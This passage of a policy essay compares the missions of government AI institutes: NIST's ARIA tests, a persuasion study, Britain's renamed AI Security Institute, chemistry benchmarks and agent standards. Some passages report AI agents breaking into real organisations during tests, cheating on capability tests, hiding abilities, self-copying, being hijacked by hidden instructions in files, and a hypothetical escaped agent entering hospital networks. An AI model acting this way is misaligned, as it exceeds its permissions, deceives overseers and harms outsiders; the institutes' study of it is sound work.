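| Larger group | 90,000 | 2% | 1,800 |
| Smaller group | 10,000 | 12% | 1,200 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 3% | 3,000 |

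The assistant passes, but people in the smaller group are six times as likely to get a wrong decision. They make up a tenth of the claimants but receive 40% of the wrong decisions.

The average is each group's error rate multiplied by its share of the claimants: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. With these shares, the smaller group's error rate could rise to 22% before the average reached the 4% limit. If the group made up only 1% of claimants, the assistant could get every one of their cases wrong and the average would still be 2.98%. A limit on the average therefore gives smaller groups less protection, and an agency that wants to protect them needs a separate limit for them.

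The test also needs enough data from the smaller group. A random sample of 200 claimants would include about 20 from that group, and the assistant might err for two of them. The exact 95% interval for 2 errors in 20 runs from about 1% to 32%, which is too wide to distinguish a 12% error rate from a 2% one. If staff deliberately sampled 300 people from the smaller group and found 36 errors, the interval would narrow to about 9–16%. They would then have to weight each group by its true share of claimants when calculating the overall error rate.

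Staff should choose in advance which groups to compare. If they made 20 independent comparisons where no real difference existed, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they would have a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Even a real gap needs an explanation. The smaller group may have irregular earnings, which are hard for anyone to assess, and the clerks may have made mistakes for 15% of the group before the assistant was introduced. If so, the assistant has reduced the harm, and removing it would make matters worse. This is the main reason to compare the assistant with the old procedure as well as with a fixed limit.

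### NIST's experiment with three kinds of test

In 2024 the US standards agency NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that studies AI systems together with the people who use them. NIST intended the results to support the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three harmless tasks that stand in for more serious ones.

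One task was to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information. Another was to plan meals around a person's diet, which represents the risks of personalised AI, including harmful bias. The third was to plan a trip, where the risk is that an application will confidently state something false.

NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, it gave the meal planner a fixed list of prompts, including a request for barbecue food that a person with coeliac disease could eat. In red teaming, people tried to make the meal planner recommend ingredients that the user could not eat. In field testing, people planned a meal to suit themselves and then filled in a questionnaire, which asked, among other things, whether they would cook it.

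An application could fail by withholding permitted information as well as by releasing prohibited information. This rule matters for a human-centred mission because an assistant that refuses every difficult question may look safe but be useless to the person asking.

NIST combined the experts' labels and the users' ratings into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. NIST (2025) published three examples:

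| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, since each did a different task. The television guide did worse with ordinary users than in its other tests. They reported no spoilers, but rated it so poorly for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction that it received a risk score of 5 on each. Perhaps the guide avoided spoilers by telling people very little. The meal planner did much better with ordinary users than on the fixed prompts, which included a request for food "the more raw, the better". So a fixed list of prompts can make an application look safer or more dangerous than it is in ordinary use.

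The scores are illustrative and have no uncertainty intervals, which NIST lists as work still to do. The labels behind them were also hard to produce. In one set of uncalibrated judgments on whether an application had broken its rules, experts answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. In the field test, people used the chatbots in NIST's test environment on tasks that NIST had set, so the test did not show longer-term effects in ordinary use, such as what happens when a patient follows a chatbot's meal plan for a month.

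ARIA is still active. On 18 September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind. In August it had asked for comments on a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon, which UMBC (2026) describes as a way for organisations to fit tests to the real-world risks of their systems. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explains that ARIA is not a certification programme. NIST is supplying methods, and hospitals and agencies still need somebody to apply them.

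### Measuring how AI changes people's minds

An institute can also study effects on people in large controlled experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Five of its eight authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. To help the human partners compete with the AI, the researchers offered most groups of them cash prizes of up to £1,000 and paid the debaters, who included four world champions, to prepare.

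| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 without them. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

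These findings could help a body that oversees political campaigning decide what to limit. Capping the length and speed of automated messages might remove AI's advantage over a skilled human, though AI would still be about as persuasive as one.

Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for groups that might be more vulnerable. AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, and it was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

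A further experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of those from the opinion experiments rated their views again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A single conversation just before a vote therefore looks more worrying than one a year earlier, but nobody yet knows what many conversations would do. The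 participants were also paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on each political conversation, and voters at home may stop much sooner.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

In May 2024, when the first institutes were less than a year old, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the British institute and others were wrong to test models instead of the products the public uses. It said that developers can game existing tests, which are also poor at detecting effects on minority communities. Small changes to a product can also alter its behaviour, so a test of one version may be of little use for judging the next. Its main criticism was that safety depends on who uses a system and where, so nobody can establish it by testing a model "in a vacuum".

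The paper compared AI models with medicines. A drug regulator knows roughly which patients will take a drug and at what dose, and can weigh its benefits against its harms, whereas a model such as GPT-4 may end up in a homework app or a hospital. The paper called for the British institute to work with sector regulators, for example by studying AI tools that the government was trying out. It also called for the institute to have legal power over releases, which raises the separate problem of who acts on results.

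The first two criticisms still hold. AISI found cheating in its own capability tests, which is a further reason to distrust a score on its own, and it can't ensure that the version it tested is the one a bank or school will use next year.

Institutes and researchers have partly answered the third criticism. ARIA adds human users to model tests, Japan's institute has written guidance for healthcare, and AISI has studied persuasion and emotional support. Outside government, *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, sets out ways to run field tests and red teaming where organisations use AI. Such work is still a small share of the total. CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks* reports that 85.6% of evaluations cover model capabilities, 9.1% cover effects on wider systems and 5.3% cover interaction with people. CREST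 is a British centre for research on security threats, so the complaint now comes from security researchers as well as rights campaigners.

The criticism is convincing against anyone who treats a model test as proof that products are safe, but the British institute has always declined to do that. It is less convincing against tests for severe misuse, because if a model can break into a company's network by itself, that is worth knowing whichever product it ends up in. The medical comparison also supports using both kinds of test, since developers test a drug in the laboratory before they give it to patients. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that laboratory tests are valuable but objects to stopping there.

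### Is this a sensible job for an institute?

The first argument for this mission is that the harms are already happening. In the benefits example, 1,200 people received wrong decisions, which an institute can establish without estimating the yearly probability of a disaster. The agency can find those people, pay them and repair the fault. The institute also doesn't need a frontier developer's cooperation, since a government can give its own testers access to its offices. And a study of people can overturn an expectation based on the model alone, as the laboratory trial with biology novices did.

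A common worry is that this mission has no natural boundary. AI affects work, schooling, medicine and friendship, and a staff of fifty could spend a decade on any of them. Japan's institute says its subject ranges from the security of AI systems to intellectual property and personal data, and it sets its scope "flexibly", which gives managers few grounds for refusing work. The remedy is a rule for choosing what to study. For example, an institute could take only uses of AI that affect many people, where mistakes are serious or hard to reverse, and where no other public body has the skills to test the system. It would still miss some problems, but it could explain why it hadn't studied them.

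That rule also helps answer the objection that equality bodies, privacy authorities and sector regulators already do this work. They have the legal powers but may lack the skills to test AI. An institute can run the technical study at a regulator's request and leave the legal judgment to the regulator. Where a medicines agency already has its own AI testers, a second team would be a waste, so the institute should only offer its methods.

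Political disagreement is harder to avoid. Governments differ about what counts as bias, and a new government may drop the subject, as Britain's did when it removed bias and free speech from its institute's remit in 2025. Staff can reduce disagreement by reporting plain outcomes, such as how many eligible people the assistant refused, because people who disagree about fairness can usually agree that an eligible person should be paid. Somebody still has to choose which groups to compare, and that choice will never be purely technical, so the institute should publish its reasons in advance.

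Studies of effects on people are also slow. NIST published the plan for its ARIA pilot in May 2024 and the report in November 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues collected their main data over seven months and used both Claude Opus 4.1 and its successor, 4.6, in that time. Studies like these are too slow to provide a warning about a model due for release in three weeks. They are better suited to systems that stay in place for years, as software in public offices often does, and to findings about people, which change more slowly than models do. An institute can also publish early results if it labels them as early. The persuasion researchers reported the immediate effects in June and added in September that the effects faded, so a reader who saw only the June results would have had a much more alarming picture.

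Field studies are also expensive, and a sceptic may reasonably ask whether the money would do more good if it helped to prevent one catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is too uncertain to settle that by calculation. But the sceptic can't fairly claim that everyday harms are trivial, or that someone else is bound to be addressing them.

### Sharing staff with frontier testers

The two missions overlap where a danger depends on how AI affects what people think or do. Persuasion is the clearest case, since a hostile government could use the same techniques as a charity. Trials of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work also need volunteers, control groups and statisticians. So do studies of human oversight, which protects against losing control of an AI agent only if the overseer can tell when it has gone wrong. An institute with both missions can employ one team for such experiments.

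Hackenburg and colleagues released their data and code but, under AISI policy, kept most of the conversations private because they contain personal data and because someone could use transcripts labelled with their results to train more persuasive models. An outside researcher who wants to know how the AI spoke to a vulnerable group can read only a few examples.

Frontier and human-centred teams compete most sharply over which system to test and how. A frontier team wants the most capable unreleased model, with its safeguards off and experts drawing out its best performance. A human-centred team wants the cheaper model that the benefits office bought last year, with its safeguards on and a tired clerk using it. The frontier team treats a refusal as a sign that a safeguard is working, while the human-centred team has to ask whether the person had a legitimate question. Both teams also need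 the same programmers, who could spend this month either building a harder cyber range or connecting the agency's assistant to a field test. The frontier team will usually have the closer deadline, so programmers will keep getting called away from the slower human-centred work unless the institute reserves people for it.

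## A national security mission

An institute with a security mission begins with people who intend harm, such as fraudsters or hostile states, and studies what AI allows them to do. It does not begin with unintended harms, such as those a benefits assistant can cause by making unfair decisions about thousands of people.

Its tests overlap heavily with frontier-risk testing, since both cover hacking and weapons. But frontier testers start with the newest model and look for the worst it could do, while security staff start with a known kind of opponent and examine the tools that opponent is likely to use, which may be old or mediocre. For example, someone can make sexual images of children with a small image generator on a home computer, so a security team has reason to test that program even though a frontier team does not.

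The results also go to different people. Frontier testers report early to the developer, while security staff work mainly for police, defence and intelligence bodies. These bodies may want to use a finding before anyone else hears of it, so secrecy is a routine part of this mission. Suppose testers discover that a model can break into a common make of router. The developer would like to know at once, but an intelligence agency may first want to find out whether a foreign state is already using the same method, and ask the testers to keep quiet in the meantime.

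### Britain's change of name

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the change matched what most people would expect such an institute to do.

Kyle added a criminal misuse team, which was to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess models' scientific abilities with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He said the government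 would share those results with allies but could not discuss them in public.

The remit no longer included bias and freedom of speech. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that his department would deal with them elsewhere. It had the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias, and a programme on AI assurance, which means having someone other than the developer check whether a system meets stated requirements.

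Ministers were less clear about what would stay the same. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release for the announcement, quoted Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change", but it also introduced a new team and ruled out two subjects. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, added that the institute had focused on security from the start. The government still appeared to be concerned about loss of human control, although the release listed only weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns. In Munich on the same day, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic", and his letter ten days later warned of risks from "the models themselves".

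### How far the research changed

The institute's own lists of work are better evidence than the speeches. They show more continuity than the new name would suggest.

| Subject | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, chemistry and biology | Among the first tests, reported in May 2024 | Continued |
| Autonomous action by AI | Among the first tests | Continued, with research on alignment and control |
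| Crime | Part of a wider category of misuse | A separate team, with the Home Office |
| Persuasion and effects on society | Planned in the 2023 founding paper | Continued, with large experiments |
| Bias | Planned in 2023 but missing from the tests reported in May 2024 | Outside the remit |

AISI's research agenda after the renaming listed six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that can serve good or harmful ends), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. At least two of these include harm that can occur without an attacker. An autonomous system can do damage by behaving unexpectedly, and societal resilience concerns what happens when a whole economy comes to depend on AI.

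The institute's staff did work on these subjects. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by the institute's director, reports that it built a test for early signs of AI systems copying themselves, tried out ways to detect models that hide their abilities, and published a persuasion study with more than 76,000 participants. The work listed that most clearly reflects the new mission is a series of exercises with national security partners, which prepared officials for sudden advances in AI.

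The new crime team took longer to appear. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported in July, five months after the announcement, that the institute was advertising for someone to lead the work.

Loss of control has since become more prominent, and the institute still appears to be concerned with it. In November 2026 its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they told him that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months" and that nobody had reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

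The renaming therefore seems to have changed the institute's partners and its public justification more than its science. The institute dropped bias, but this was mostly planned work, since the early tests had not covered it. However, the list of subjects on the institute's website doesn't show how many people work on each, so staff may have moved from societal resilience to criminal misuse while both remained listed.

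### Borrowing secrets in the United States

The United States brought security expertise into its institute without moving it out of a civilian agency. In November 2024 its AI Safety Institute, now called CAISSI, set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Defense Department, including its digital and AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects government networks
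- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cyber security agency
- the National Institutes of Health, the main federal body for medical research

The institute chairs the group. Members develop tests together, carry out joint risk assessments and try to break models' safeguards. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. NIST counted participants from six departments and agencies at the start, including its own parent department, and from more than ten by May 2026. This growth shows that agencies still wanted to join after a change of president, but it doesn't show how many models the members have tested or how well.

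The arrangement gives the institute usable results while keeping most of its staff away from classified material. If a model gives a confident answer to a question about the design of a nuclear weapon, a computer scientist at a standards agency can't tell whether it is right. A physicist with a security clearance at one of the Energy Department's weapons laboratories can judge the answer, and may be able to send back a score without revealing the secret behind it.

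The institute also has to take the laboratory's score on trust. If the laboratory marks an answer as harmless because its physicists misread the question, nobody at the institute could tell. Having two cleared experts score the same answers separately would reduce this risk. The chair of such a group can also lose control of its agenda to larger members, and there is already a proposal for the NSA to review models itself.

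### DualChem, a test of chemical knowledge

Some security tests come from companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one called DualChem. Scale AI, which builds testing systems, developed it with the US centre under a research agreement announced in February 2025. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

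DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can easily recognise. DualChem's questions are ambiguous, because the same chemical process may lead to a medicine or a poison. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half correctly. The best reached roughly 67%.

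With 600 questions, chance affects the score much less than it does in ten runs on a cyber range. If the questions are a fair sample of similar ones, a score of 67% has a 95% interval of about 63% to 71%, so the best models almost certainly know more of this chemistry than a model that scores 50%. Scale also kept the questions from developers, so models should not have seen them in training. This makes the test more useful for comparing each new model with the last.

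The score doesn't measure how much a model would help a beginner. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. But a question set tests only the model, and in the biology trial such testing was a poor guide to what beginners could do in the laboratory. Chemistry may be different, but finding out would require a trial. A score of 67% is also hard to judge without knowing how human chemists do on the same questions.

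Scale's findings on refusals may be more useful to officials. Models answered most of the questions that they recognised could serve a harmful purpose, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. This suggests that their safeguards don't account for the balance between risk and benefit. Answering wasn't necessarily wrong every time, since most people who ask how to synthesise a protein have a good reason.

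Scale itself reported all these results. It has an interest in the test looking valuable, because it would like to build more such tests for the government. Since the questions are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are sound. The US centre could reassure people by running the test itself and publishing the scores with a few retired questions.

### Cyber defence and emergencies in Britain

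The British institute's role grew again in 2026, after AI agents broke into real organisations during tests. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced several measures. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the government would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (where programmers keep source code) across 18 departments. The figure doesn't show how many of the flaws were dangerous.

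The Government Cyber Unit ran that programme. AISI's new task was to help the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport plan what the government should do when AI agents cause serious harm. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers warned that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments are used to.

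Suppose a company's agent escapes from a test and starts entering hospital networks. Someone has to work out which model it is and get the developer to shut it down. Others have to warn the hospitals, then look for stolen passwords or copies of the agent. The NCSC knows how to deal with intrusions, and AISI knows how agents behave and whom to call at the developer, so it makes sense for the two to plan together.

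But an institute that helps respond to emergencies needs people on call, and the best candidates are the cyber specialists who would otherwise be testing the next model. AISI also has a possible conflict of interest, because agents in its own tests have acted against outsiders too. If that happened again, AISI could end up investigating its own accident. The NCSC or another body should lead in such a case, with AISI providing technical help.

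The October measures were mostly statements of intent. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, pointed out that they contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on AI developers. The government went a little further a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. The details depend on later rules and consultation with industry.

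An attack in late November made the need for such plans more obvious. It forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records Burnham's view that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. People who depend on the ministry for their income need protection from attackers as well as from a faulty benefits assistant.

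### Expertise, money and political support

The best argument for a security mission is that it gives an institute access to people who understand how attacks work, from weapons scientists to detectives who know which scams criminals use. But an institute can get this help without making security its whole purpose. In 2023 the British institute planned to work with the defence and security community, and the United States set up TRAINS while its institute still had "safety" in its name. A formal security mission probably makes such partnerships easier to maintain, because helping the institute then counts as part of the partners' job.

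Ministers are also willing to fund security work. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that AISI would receive an additional £120 million, nearly twice its earlier annual budget. The government promised another £100 million for a laboratory that would use AI to detect and track biological threats. It said the package was needed to protect infrastructure and public services from attack.

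The money came after months of alarming incidents, which might have increased the institute's budget whatever it was called, so it is hard to credit the mission alone. The American centre has chaired a national security taskforce since 2024, yet its budget hasn't grown.

Political support across parties is harder to measure, but the record is encouraging. A Conservative government founded the British institute, and Labour renamed it and later gave it more money. TRAINS began under President Biden and grew under President Trump. Politicians who disagree about bias or free speech can usually agree to stop terrorists and fraudsters. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that a cross-party committee of British MPs described AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise in November 2026. But both institutes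 had survived a change of government before they were renamed, so the new names can't fully explain their support.

### Secrecy, trust and the harms left out

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. When AISI publishes a cyber test, outsiders can see that it made only ten runs and that nobody was defending the network. They can't check a result in this way if only allied governments receive it. Developers also lose out if they never learn why an official distrusts their model.

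AISI still publishes a great deal, including on sensitive subjects. On 26 October 2026, for example, it published two pieces on the risks of biological AI models, including an assessment of whether a particular safeguard holds up against further training. But readers can't tell what share of its work they are seeing, and a later government could reduce that share without announcing it. The US centre has already halted publication. An institute could guard against this by committing to disclose the date and general subject of every test, even when the findings have to stay secret.

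Close ties to the police and intelligence services may also reduce public trust in an institute. People who talk to a chatbot about their mental health might be less willing to let researchers read the conversations if the researchers' institute works with the Home Office. When the British institute narrowed its remit, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact objected, while Kyle said the new remit was what most people expected. Neither claim is good evidence of what the public thinks, and a survey before and after the change would have been cheap. Regardless, an institute should keep its volunteers' data away from its security partners and tell the volunteers that it does.

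The largest gap is harm that involves no adversary, as in the benefits example. Kyle replied that his department handled bias through other programmes. That is reasonable if those programmes have testers who can examine a system in use, but a scheme that supports other people's solutions doesn't provide such testers. A government that gives its institute a security mission should therefore name and fund the body that will test for everyday harms.

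The boundary of a national security mission can move. British ministers have treated loss of control as a security matter because the damage could threaten the whole country, even though an AI system that escapes its instructions may have no human enemy behind it. By the same reasoning, a future minister could include the failure of an AI system that runs the electricity grid, but would struggle to include unfair hiring software, because it harms people one at a time and doesn't look like a national emergency.

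Security work can also complicate cooperation abroad. Governments share secrets only with those they trust, and even close allies put their own interests first. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in September 2026 Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until American laboratories had tested them. Britain's amended Cyber Bill would limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). That limit applies to information under the bill, not to AISI's test results, but a similar limit on AISI's work would exclude the Japanese and Singaporean institutes.

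Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and asked it to publish proposals for international standards. A security institute can do this if it separates its methods from its findings. Japan, for example, could run AISI's test on its own networks without knowing which British network a model broke into.

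## A mission of standards, adoption and national competitiveness

A testing method that several countries share is on its way to becoming a technical standard, which is an agreed way of measuring, making or describing something. An institute with a standards and competitiveness mission spends most of its time on such standards. Its government hopes the standards will lead people to trust AI and buy it, preferably from domestic firms.

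### Why standards might help an industry

Suppose 50 hospitals are considering note-taking assistants from 20 suppliers, each with one product. If every hospital tests every product in its own way, they need 1,000 rounds of testing. If they all accept one method, they need only 20, one for each product. Each hospital would still need some checks of its own, since an assistant that works in a quiet clinic may fail in a noisy emergency department. But the hospitals wouldn't have to repeat the shared tests, and small suppliers would no longer have to pay for 50 different ones.

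Buyers may also hold back because they can't tell a good product from a bad one. A supplier that has spent money on security then struggles to charge for it. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* applies this reasoning to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, such as managing email or shopping. NIST fears that the market will fragment and adoption will stall if people can't rely on agents and agents can't work with other software.

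Standards also affect which companies have to pay to change their products. If a standard requires agents to record their actions in a format that one company already uses, that company's rivals have to rebuild their products. Governments therefore want their own experts to write the first draft. But if a standard favours one country's firms too openly, other countries have a reason to reject it, and a rejected standard does little for exports.

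### The American change of June 2025

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI. Lutnick said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

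The statement gave the centre six tasks. The centre was to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards, test for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers, and coordinate with defence, energy and intelligence agencies. It was also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden dangers in adversaries' systems, and represent American interests abroad.

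By March 2026 the centre described its work under five focus areas, which NIST (2026) presented to its advisory committee. These overlap with the earlier tasks but differ in emphasis.

| Focus area, March 2026 | Closest task, June 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spread AI through the US economy | Help industry develop voluntary standards | Adoption at home became a goal in itself |
| Shape international conditions so that others adopt US AI | Resist burdensome foreign regulation and secure US dominance of international standards | The centre now also wants foreign customers |
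| Track competition with China | Compare US and adversary systems | The centre names the rival |
| Support secure deployment of US AI | Write security guidelines and test for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Security now serves deployment |
| Protect US AI from adversaries | Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Concern about dangerous imports now extends to attacks on American AI |

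The last focus area has already led the centre to plan guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a model on a better model's answers.

Some observers saw little change in 2025. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson was largely right about the daily work, since in 2026 the centre still tested models for hacking, chemical and biological risks and chaired the national security taskforce.

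The purpose of the work changed more. None of the five areas mentions severe harm to the public, so a test for loss of control, for example, now has to be justified as support for secure deployment. That could determine which project a manager cancels when the centre's small budget runs short. The centre has since become CAISSI, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports on a bill that would establish it in law.

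### How a standard is made

Standards work often begins with research on measurement. If one model answers 84% of a set of questions correctly and another 86%, a buyer needs to know whether the difference is just luck. In AI 800-3, NIST tested a statistical method for this on results from 22 frontier models and three sets of questions. The method often estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. NIST intended the results for both buyers and testers of AI.

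Staff then turn what they have learned into a draft and ask for comments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models with fixed sets of tasks. One response, *NIST benchmark reliability*, argued that evaluators should make reliability an objective alongside accuracy. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time may complete the same four tasks out of five on every attempt, or it may fail at random. If it fails at random, it has only a 33% chance of completing a given task five times in a row (0.8⁵), which is a serious problem if its job is to pay invoices.

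NIST can publish a guide like this itself, but formal standards usually come from separate standards organisations, where companies and experts negotiate the text, which can take years. In a pilot called "zero drafts", NIST writes a preliminary text using public comments and then works with others to submit it to such an organisation. By March 2026 it had published outlines for two drafts, one on testing AI and one on documenting models and data. Starting from a draft should save time, and it gives NIST a strong influence over the result because the other participants begin by discussing NIST's text.

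The success of a voluntary standard depends on whether other people find it useful. AI 800-2 had some early success abroad. In July 2026 the international network of institutes, NAAIMES (2026), left the special problems of testing agents out of its own guide and referred readers to AI 800-2, among other sources.

The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which CAISI launched on 17 February 2026, shows how long the process can take. It supports industry-written standards, open protocols (shared rules that let programs work together), and research on agent security and identity. CAISI had already studied agent hijacking by building a copy of an office software suite, filling it with thousands of realistic files, and testing whether instructions hidden in such files could take over an agent that read them.

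About 400 submissions answered CAISI's questions on agent security, and more than 600 responded to a NIST paper on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles based partly on those responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises them. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. It should have as little access as possible, for as short a time as possible. It should also leave a record that it can't alter, and people should step in when the stakes rise.

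Today's technology does not fully meet all ten principles, and NIST still has to run demonstrations and write its practical guide. The principles alone took more than eight months. At the rate Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would have more than tripled in that time. An institute that waits for a finished standard may therefore get one that describes the agents of two years ago. Broad principles, such as giving an agent little access, should last longer than detailed test scores.

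### Government as a customer

A government can encourage companies to follow voluntary standards by using them when it buys software. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the US government. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says that CAISI will help develop tests for USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI systems. According to GSA, CAISI will help it choose benchmarks, interpret them, and test systems in real federal work. The two bodies will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

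The agreement could have a wide effect. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi in June and that GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. A supplier that wants to sell to 40 agencies has good reason to design its product around their checklist, and it will probably sell the same product to private customers.

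But neither announcement requires an agency to use the guidelines or to reject a product that does badly. GSA says it wants to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". Speed and security can conflict. If testers find in the last week before a purchase that an assistant leaks personal data, an agency in a hurry may buy it anyway. The checklist will protect people only if somebody has the authority to delay the purchase.

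### Grading a Chinese rival

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from a Chinese company that anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) compares it with three American models on nine benchmarks. These are some of the results for DeepSeek and the two strongest American models:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
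| Software, secret tasks (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Software, public tasks (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

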